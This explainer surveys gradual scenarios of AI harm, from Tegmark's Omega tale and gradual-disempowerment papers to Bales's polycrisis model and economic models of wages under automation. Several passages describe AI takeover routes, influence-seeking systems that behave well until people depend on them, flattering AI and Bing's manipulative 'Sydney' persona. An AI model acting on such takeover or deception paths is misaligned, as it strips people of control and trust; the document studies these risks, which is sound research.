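# Step-by-step scenarios of AI harm: from job automation to corporate power to state control of citizens

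## What is the step-by-step story of AI harm, and where does it come from?

Step-by-step scenarios of AI harm describe how artificial intelligence could damage a society through a chain of changes, most of which look ordinary when they happen. In a common version, companies replace workers with AI, the firms that own the AI grow very rich and use their money to gain influence over the state, and a few people end up with the means to control everyone else. The story doesn't require a machine that hates humanity, so it can reach people who find killer robots implausible.

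In a step-by-step scenario, AI causes great harm through many ordinary steps over years, with no single decisive event. The opposite is a sudden takeover by AI systems or a small group.

### The four steps and what joins them

Without characters and dates, the story looks like this:

1. AI systems take over most of the tasks that people did for pay.
2. The companies that own those systems collect much of the money that used to go out as wages, and become richer than any company today.
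3. The companies, or the few people who run them, gain decisive influence over government.
4. Government, companies or both use AI to watch, persuade and coerce citizens, who can no longer remove them.

Any of these could happen and lead nowhere. Three causal claims keep the story moving.

Automation makes AI companies rich only if they can keep the money that employers save on wages. Employers will pay something for AI that replaces workers, but if many suppliers offer similar AI, the price falls and the gain goes to employers and their customers. The story therefore assumes that a few owners keep the gain. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes the general claim in *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems. She writes that, by default, less money will go to workers and more to the owners of capital.

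Wealth can lead to political influence by two routes, which many accounts don't separate. The first is spending on lobbying, media and campaigns, as happens now. The second, a newer idea, is that governments stop needing their citizens. Healthy, contented people make productive workers and pay taxes, so even a selfish government has reason to look after them. Hadshar argues that this reason disappears if AI companies supply most of the revenue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population, and that this bargain may fail when that need disappears.

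The step from influence to control depends on the claim that AI can replace the people who carry out rulers' orders. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to do this, and people sometimes refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove that check. This explains how control becomes possible, but a full version of the story also has to explain why companies that already get what they want from government would go on to repress anybody.

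Some versions add a shortcut near the start, in which an AI makes its owner rich by predicting the stock market before it has replaced many workers. The best-known early version discusses this shortcut but rejects it.

### The Tale of the Omega Team

MIT professor Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* with a fictional story about a secretive group inside a technology company, which Nautilus magazine reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The group, the Omegas, have built an AI named Prometheus that lags behind people in many areas but is extraordinary at programming AI systems. They launch it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once, and by 2 p.m. its fifth version has far exceeded their performance benchmarks. That night they put it to work earning money.

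The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small chores for pay, such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half of the categories of chores acceptably. The Omegas rent computers from Amazon's cloud business, run the task software under thousands of invented names, and earn more than $2 for every $1 of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours and the Omegas reinvest the proceeds, so their money doubles every eight hours and grows eightfold each day. This growth soon uses up the available chores, and at about $1 million a day the Omegas can take no more without attracting notice. A more capable AI would not raise this limit, because it comes from the size of the market.

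So they look for something bigger, and first consider the stock market. New rules on derivatives, introduced after a crash the year before, limit what they could do there. Their larger objection is that they expect to beat other investors easily but earn far less than they could by selling their own products. In Tegmark's story, they make their fortune from products instead. Trading comes up again much later, when investment firms find that their algorithms have begun to trail simple index funds because someone keeps outsmarting them.

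A computer game made with $1 million of computing might earn $250 million in a week, but it has to run on customers' own machines, where code written by Prometheus could escape. Films don't carry that risk, so the Omegas open a site for animated series at 49 cents an episode. Within a month it takes in $10 million a day. After two months it has passed Netflix, and after three it earns over $100 million a day.

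The Omegas then start technology firms. Prometheus writes research reports, and hired engineers build from them, believing that colleagues elsewhere did the research. Start-ups that appear unconnected release better batteries, solar panels, medicines and robots. Over several years, the robots replace most workers in trades including manufacturing, transport, retail, construction and farming. The Omegas' companies spend a good part of their profits hiring the people who lost those jobs for community projects, from child care to schools.

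The last stage is political. Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels, which they deliberately run at a loss to earn trust. About two years after the launch, they start to persuade the public, and support grows for a programme of seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and smaller military budgets. The programme's hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt it win landslides. The companies combine their charitable work in a "Humanitarian Alliance", which grows to have a larger budget than all governments combined and becomes a world government in practice. The few dictators who resist fall to coups and uprisings planned to remove them.

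Unlike in the four-step story, the fortune comes before the robots, and the ending is milder. Most voters believe that their lives are getting better. Tegmark explains that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the Omegas could win them over with a modest share of their own profits. Nobody has to frighten these citizens, and few of them know that they have lost the ability to choose anything else.

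### Gradual on the surface

To the public in the tale, all this takes years and looks like a technology boom. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on Overcoming Bias, pointed to the sudden advance that comes first. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively fast.) One small team finds a method of self-improvement that nobody else is close to finding, and keeps it secret. The machine goes from subhuman to superhuman at its main task within hours. Hanson notes that the takeover could have gone much faster, and that only the Omegas' caution slows it down.

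Tegmark's book openly states the two assumptions, a "fast takeoff" that lasts days rather than decades and a "unipolar outcome" in which one entity controls the Earth. It grants that other companies would have caught up in a slower takeoff, and it also explores slower cases with several competing powers. Hanson objects that the book gives little reason to expect a fast takeoff. Technology has mostly improved in small steps, and leading teams have usually had modest leads. A team that found a fast enough way to grow could certainly stay ahead, but that doesn't show how likely a team is to find one. Even the human capacity for language and culture, which Hanson considers the closest precedent, took roughly a million years to put people in charge.

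That is a strong objection to the tale as a forecast. It also shows that the generic story doesn't fully explain why wealth becomes concentrated, since without a secret lead, rivals copy the product and prices fall.

Hadshar's own scenario follows the four steps more closely than Tegmark's. Like his, it includes a jump in AI ability, but it also involves a government. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors are only months behind. Because it fears China, the US government places all American AI development under one council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president wants to block a merger that would give one firm 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI, but the council's AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse,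 and the plan is abandoned. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals, assess the options and filter the news.

In this scenario, the state drives much of the concentration of power because it fears a rival, and Apex needs a lead of only months. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put more weight on slow changes in wealth and public understanding than most stories about coups do. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, replied that the details could begin to feel like science fiction, and that rich companies already sway politics without such results. Hadshar conceded that if AI stayed at its current level forever, power would become moderately concentrated, within the range seen in history. Extreme concentration depends on AI that can do most or all human work, because only then would ordinary people have no labour left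 to withhold.

### Misuse, misalignment and harm that nobody intends

Scenarios also differ in who, if anyone, wants the bad outcome. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crises partly by intent (whether an actor aims at the result) and partly by autonomy (whether a human approves the decisive action or the AI carries it out alone). These two criteria distinguish three kinds of harm that newcomers often confuse.

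In human misuse, the AI follows orders and the problem is the people giving them. The Omegas are an example, even if they mean well. In misalignment, the AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The Omegas fear this too, so they keep Prometheus off the internet and give up the games market. Harm can also arise without any person or machine intending it, when many parties each do what is sensible for themselves and the combined results are bad. Jan Kulveit and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, among others, have studied this kind of accumulated harm.

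Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, presented Amodei's essay as more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. The essay treats the dangers separately. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses appeared in a data centre, and he lists five dangers: the geniuses' own aims, their use by terrorists, their use by the powerful to seize power, economic disruption, and side effects of very fast change. Job loss and state repression are therefore in different chapters, and repression does not depend on job loss happening first. Among those who might seize power, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last, because the companies have the computers and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

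Amodei connects the two subjects in the essay's pages on wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US output, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote the essay. Amodei thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he imagines AI-related companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year. These are guesses by someone who knows the technology well and also sells it, and he writes that he does not intend "to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

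*Gradual AI Disempowerment* is a public explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded. In it, Eisenpress (2024) expects companies to adopt AI managers because those that refuse will lose to competitors that do, and political parties to follow for the same reason. Nobody intends any harm up to this point. The danger then comes from misalignment, because an AI with an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" will gather power, which helps with almost any goal. Eisenpress gives two kinds of precedent. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices, though no one on Wall Street wanted that. Hitler and Putin rose through democratic processes and gradually removed the checks on their power. The crash is a fair example of unintended harm. The dictators show that a takeover can be gradual, but both men wanted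 power, so their careers are no evidence that an AI manager would want it.

The clearest recent scenario of unintended harm is economic. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) as a memo from June 2028 and describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, every firm acts rationally. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which improves and allows more layoffs. Displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs with still more AI. By mid-2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has dropped from 56 percent to 46 percent in four years.

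The memo drew wide attention over a weekend, and stock markets fell the following Monday, 23 February 2026. The Dow Jones index lost 821.9 points, or 1.7 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) listed American Express and Blackstone, both named in the memo, among the stocks that fell, and reported that IBM dropped 13 percent. It is hard to say how much of this the memo caused. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) tied IBM's fall to new features in an Anthropic coding product, and investors were also uneasy about tariffs.

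*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a rebuttal that the trading firm published within days. Citadel argued that new technology spreads slowly at first, and that mass automation would push up the price of computing power until human labour was cheaper for some tasks. It also argued that owners reinvest their profits, spend them or pay them in tax, so total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing. Advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year. The rebuttal is persuasive against the slump but weaker against the shift of income from workers to owners. The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause", the decades of early British industrialisation when output per head grew and wages stagnated, as an example of how an economy can keep growing while the first two steps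 of the story come true.

Citrini's scenario also stops before anyone captures the state. AI fortunes far exceed those of the Gilded Age, but crowds blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks and Washington debates a tax on AI computing. Lobbyists fight back, and the memo ends before the outcome is decided. Great wealth has made the AI companies a political target, whereas in the four-step story it gives them influence.

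## How could many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Citrini's memo describes a deep recession, and countries recover from recessions. Researchers who study the worst outcomes of AI focus on lasting damage. They call an outcome an existential catastrophe if humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Three academic papers try to explain how a series of smaller harms could lead to such a catastrophe without a sudden takeover.

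An early account of this kind of catastrophe is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that because AI improves by trial and error, it will be best at goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and an AI system rewarded for lowering the number would be rewarded equally for either. People would correct such failures until the corrections became too complicated for human judgement. Christiano called this gradual failure "going out with a whimper". He also described a sudden one, "going out with a bang", in which influence-seeking AI systems behave well until a war or a cyberattack leaves people too dependent on them to recover.

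### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without people. If machines can do the work, that second protection weakens even if nobody loses the right to vote. The paper uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for people's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in running all three. The authors also made this argument in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

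Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to be paid, and the customer can pay for it because they earn money from their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and workers have received about 60 percent of output for over a century. If AI does the work, people lose their leverage as workers and much of their money as consumers, and businesses have less reason to produce what they want.

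Companies have other reasons to replace people besides the pressure from rivals that Eisenpress describes. They can copy an AI system using only computing power, without the years it takes to train a human expert. Replacing staff with software also frees them from having to provide minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions. And when students and firms believe that machines will soon take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so people get worse at the work before the machines arrive.

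Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because supplying human necessities is no longer profitable. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages early on would therefore not be evidence against the theory, which makes it hard to test while there is still time to act.

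The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited the damage any ideology could do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep an idea alive whether or not it was good for any human being. The paper compares the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider reach than ever, but the cultures have little influence on the states around them.

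An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern that began in one AI system can spread to others through human culture. But Sydney spread because it fascinated people, and AI companies now adjust their products to suppress it, so it is weak evidence that an idea could flourish without human interest.

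The paper's main argument about the state is that governments neglect people they do not need, a point Hadshar and Amodei also make. It also warns that if AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the law may become so complex that citizens cannot use it, or even understand it, without AI. And governments that want to keep human officials and soldiers will fear falling behind those that replace them with AI.

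The three systems can correct each other, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public attitudes and government policy. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody starves, but citizens now depend on the state for income while the state no longer needs their taxes, which gives it more power over them. This is a serious but not decisive problem for the most popular remedy. Pensioners already live on state payments and are hardly powerless, although they live in countries that still need workers.

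The same reasoning explains why the loss might be permanent. Past regimes took away rights and committed genocide, but they still depended on people. That left people some influence, and systems that could not support basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state would not depend on people in this way. The authors write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

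### Collapse after a long weakening

Institutions in that model can keep working smoothly while people lose control of them, but in another model they break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change works similarly, since no single emission matters much but the total does.

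Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, borrows her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts and grows as each failure overloads the next, much as the loss of one power station can bring down others on the same grid. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In her model, many different AI systems cause such local disturbances, and society gets worse at correcting itself as the damage accumulates.

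She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fakes are so widespread that reasoned public debate is nearly impossible, and AI systems adapt propaganda to each person's responses. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies monitor their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves because they might be watched.

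In this scenario, the economy is also in trouble. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems handle even their own maintenance. Governments tried a universal basic income, but companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. World trade has split into a bloc led by the US and another centred on China, each with its own technology and finance.

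Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots begin. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. Previously minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments don't coordinate a response because each has its own emergency, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

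The scenario explains well why an attack would do more damage in this world than in a healthier one. It is less convincing as a case of small harms adding up. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile system, but the trigger she chooses is a coordinated attack on three continents, which would be a disaster in any society. She also has to explain why there would be no recovery, since earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Her answer is that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Covid does show how fast disruption spreads, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't support her claim that there would be no recovery.

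Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, so the model would be useless for prevention. She replies that the complexity is real and that simpler models, such as a single machine with a dangerous goal, leave it out. She proposes that regulators in different sectors watch for warning signs and share their data, much as financial regulators do. She leaves testing the model by simulation to later research.

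*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two models. It defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event at the end, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. If this scenario is right, safety work on AI systems will not be enough, and much of the effort has to go into how society adopts AI and provides for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption common to both models, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence.

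### Harms that make other harms worse

Bales (2025) states his assumptions more explicitly in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that for the coming decades no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that nobody will build AI agents with goals that can never be satisfied, such as the standard example of an imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. He also assumes that AI will equal or exceed people at many tasks and spread through the economy and the military. Together, these assumptions rule out the usual takeover story, so a catastrophe would have to have another cause.

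The argument has three parts. First, AI will cause several distinct harms. Second, those harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Third, the total damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to be one.

The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. As an indication of scale, Bales cites the £92 million that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service. The argument can work even if some of these harms don't happen.

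The argument depends mostly on how harms interact. Some pairs of harms obviously make each other worse, as when hackers steal the designs of AI-developed weapons. Bales focuses on a more general interaction, in which some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind. He describes four ways this could happen.

Inequality can break the social contract. Bales draws on the historian Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As the gap between rich and poor grows, more people try to join the elite, to escape relative poverty and to share the elite's power. Many fail, and some of them conclude that they would do better under a different system. They find supporters among people alienated by inequality. The resulting unrest, which can include coup attempts, leaves the state less able to govern.

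Institutions can also become exhausted. Money and staff that go to one emergency are not available for the next. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, for example, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. A long run of disasters may make people defeatist, so that they stop using even the resources they have.

The rich can buy protection. An attack that shuts a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and street violence matters less to someone who lives in a gated community. The people with the most power to stop the damage would then know the least about it and have the least reason to act.

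Finally, the public can become less well informed. Disinformation gives people false beliefs and makes them distrust accurate sources, when rapid change already makes it hard to stay informed. If people can't agree on what is going wrong, they will struggle to agree on how to fix it.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the evidence for the first two comes from outside AI. But harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it asks how a space mission might fail. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are, and he doesn't claim that it does.

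Bales sees three ways a weakened society could end in catastrophe. One is extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries get the best AI and use it to gain more power. Surveillance and automated armies help them keep that power, and damaged institutions cannot break it up. The result could be totalitarian states, giant monopolies or a world under a handful of superpowers.

In another scenario, nobody ends up in control. Competition again pushes people to leave decisions to AI, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Each system serves its owners' narrow interests, and their competition may enrich a few people at the expense of the rest or end in wars that ruin everybody. Many systems also pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as economic output in place of well-being, which was Christiano's worry. A group that saw the problem and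 gave up its AI would lose to groups that kept theirs.

The remaining route is a takeover by AI. Sceptics doubt that an AI would be capable or power-seeking enough to take over a working society. Bales replies that a society in crisis is easier to take over. AI systems may already hold much of the power, and people would find it harder to notice the danger and organise against it, so a less capable AI could succeed.

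All three routes break Bales's starting assumptions, but he intended those to describe only the beginning of the process. A harder problem is that the argument requires weak states in the middle and, on the first route, very strong ones at the end. Bales suggests in a footnote that some states might grow weak while others grow strong, or that weakness might allow coups whose leaders then build strong states. Either is possible, but both require someone ready to seize the opportunity, not just an accumulation of harms.

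### Who would be left in charge

The models agree that no single event has to do all the damage. They disagree about almost everything else.

| Model | What drives the process | Who holds power at the end | Why people cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition rewards replacing people with AI | Possibly no human being; AI-run companies and institutions | Institutions no longer depend on people, so people have no leverage |
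| Kasirzadeh | Separate harms spread through connected systems and weaken them | Possibly nobody, as states fail or go to war | Crises everywhere at once prevent a joint response |
| Bales | Some harms reduce society's ability to handle the others | A small elite, many competing AI systems, or an AI that has taken over | Elites protect their position, and anyone who gives up AI loses to rivals |

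Only the small elite in Bales's model matches the ending of the four-step story. Kasirzadeh's scenario conflicts with that ending, because a government that controls its citizens through AI needs working power grids. Her model also gives the weakest reason to expect a permanent loss, because the survivors' work and cooperation would become valuable again if the machines stopped. Kulveit and colleagues better explain why the loss would be permanent, but they have the most trouble showing that no human would stay in charge.

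Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, challenges that last point in his August 2025 notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI or end with some people holding the power. He can imagine everyone losing power to AI that does what its users want, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

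Davidson objects that if AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems did earn. People with money would also decide which films and ideas found a market. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would keep competing until all of them had lost control.

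Kulveit answered in a comment below the post that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments depend on the state more than people who can also earn wages. Kulveit also argued that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. For example, officials have collected customs in the name of the English crown since about the 13th century. The monarch once had a say in the taxes and could spend the money, but now has very little to do with either. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gave a similar example in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth.

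These examples show that owners can lose their position while keeping their titles, but kings and aristocrats lost power to other people, so the examples don't show that everybody can lose it. Another commenter on Davidson's post disputed how gradual the process had been. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, monarchs lost power more through a series of violent takeovers than through a quiet decline.

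Kulveit's point about government is stronger. If AI systems ran most of the state and served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and citizens and institutions would resist. If the systems served the institution instead, officials might end up approving whatever they proposed. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. He got no direct answer to either question in the exchange.

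A co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and if some rulers took such deals, others would have to follow to keep up. Davidson thought this still sounded like a story about misaligned AI, since with aligned AI the ruler could choose a successor that represented human interests. The co-author disagreed, but then said his "true objection" was that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. This makes the danger more realistic, but it also concedes much of Davidson's case, because the AI that people end up using is misaligned.

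Readers on LessWrong, the forum where the authors had posted their paper, raised the same difficulty. One argued that owners and politicians would stay in control as long as AI did not seriously deceive its makers, had no strong legal rights and did not arrive in the middle of a world war. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with AI in charge rather than shareholders or dictators. One of the authors replied that AI could gain power in practice without gaining it in law, because competition would push people to leave decisions to it. A chief executive who noticed the harm could change one company but not its rivals. The reader was still unsure at what point people as a whole would lose power, and that question remains open.

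Davidson also tried to write the missing story himself. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, too many for an easy agreement. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths. More and more people come to believe that AI ought to inherit the world. He thought the story was coherent and "more convincing than I expected", but he still didn't consider it a major threat if AI can be made to do what people want.

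The dispute matters less for most citizens than for the elite. Davidson accepts that people whose work nobody needs may lose power to a few owners, executives and officials, and he finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing in that form. Ordinary competition would remove everyone else's influence, so the elite would not have to plan a coup.

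## How much work is AI taking over, and what happens to wages?

The four-step story begins with AI taking over paid work, and the theory of gradual disempowerment depends on the same change. But machines have been taking over work since the Industrial Revolution, and most adults in rich countries still have jobs and earn far more than their ancestors did. Anyone arguing that AI will be different has to start with why earlier machines didn't make workers poorer.

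### How automation can raise or lower wages

Economists usually divide work into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt. Making and selling one involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. A worker or a machine can do each task. New technology changes how tasks are divided between them, and affects the demand for labour in three ways.

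When machines take over a task, the people who did it have to find something else to do. This displacement lowers the demand for labour. But machines also make production cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology also creates new tasks. In the 19th century, new technology created work for machinists, engineers and conductors, and computers later created work in app development, database design and security. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

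A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

total wages = output × labour share

In the simplest version of the model, each task receives an equal, fixed share of spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and people do 60 percent of the tasks. Workers receive 60 and the owners of machines receive 40. AI then reduces people's share of the tasks to 50 percent. If output doesn't change, total wages fall to 50. For workers to receive 60 again, output has to reach 120. So with the same number of workers, average wages rise only if output grows by more than 20 percent.

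If output grows by 10 percent, workers receive 55 instead of 60, and the average wage falls by about 8 percent. If output grows by 30 percent, they receive 65 and the average wage rises by about 8 percent, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 65. If new tasks bring the human share back up to 55 percent, output has to grow by only a little more than 9 percent to keep the average wage from falling.

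Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that automation hurts workers most when it is mediocre, because a machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces displaces that worker but adds almost no output. Very capable AI might be better for wages, at least as long as some tasks are still done by people.

The gains may not outweigh the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied US industries since the Second World War and found that, even before chatbots, demand for labour had grown more slowly in the three decades leading up to their study and had almost stopped growing in the last two. Automation was displacing more labour, new tasks were creating less work, and productivity was rising more slowly.

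A more hopeful paper, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), estimates that workers' share of income is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation would raise average wages even as that share fell. According to the paper, inequality could still rise and wages could fall in some sectors. Its proof assumes competitive markets, whereas in the four-step story a few companies keep the gains.

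### If AI could do everything

People in the task model can always move to work that machines can't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens when that work runs out. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs for each, from adding up a spreadsheet, which takes very little, to walking over rough ground, which takes a lot. Each year, machines become able to do harder tasks.

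In their model, wages can collapse before machines can do everything. Displaced workers move into the remaining human tasks until there are too many workers for them. The surplus workers then have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Investment pushes wages up, because more machines and buildings make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

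In Korinek and Suh's model, if some human tasks always remain, wages depend on how fast machines take over those tasks. With the values used in their simulations, faster automation makes wages grow faster in the long run if machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. These thresholds come from illustrative assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show why the speed of automation matters as much as its extent.

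The simulations cover four cases:

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
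| Bout of automation | A large number quickly, then a long series of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI case, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stagnate. In the last case, workers become scarce again once investment catches up, so a few bad years would not necessarily mean a lasting decline. People who live on a wage would still have to wait a very long time for the recovery.

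Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Deliberately slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

Pascual Restrepo, who helped to develop the task model, disputes that wages would collapse. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he argues that a worker will always be worth something, because a person who does a job saves the computing power that a machine would need for it, and computing power costs money. In his model, wages after AGI settle at or below the value of that saving, and on average they are higher than before AGI. But they then stop rising with the economy. Nearly all the income from further growth goes to the owners of computing power,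 and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect human work. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade if each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. Restrepo replies that the supply of AI, unlike the supply of people, keeps growing. If only people did some essential task, such as producing energy, that task would eventually limit the growth of the whole economy, so it would become worth automating. People might keep "supplementary" work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but if their wages rose too far, machines would be cheaper there too.

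The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about how hard human work is to reproduce. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, one unit of machinery replaces one unit of labour in any task a machine can do. In Restrepo's model, the computing power needed to replace labour varies between tasks, so people can specialise in the work that requires the most.

Restrepo's limit may also be a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains still have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing capacity of the world's computers. Labour could lose its importance much sooner if AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

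His argument also requires computing power to grow without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption and shows that people would keep some essential physical tasks if automating those tasks took more computing power than the world could ever supply. But other physical limits can hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, it holds back investment, and wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case.

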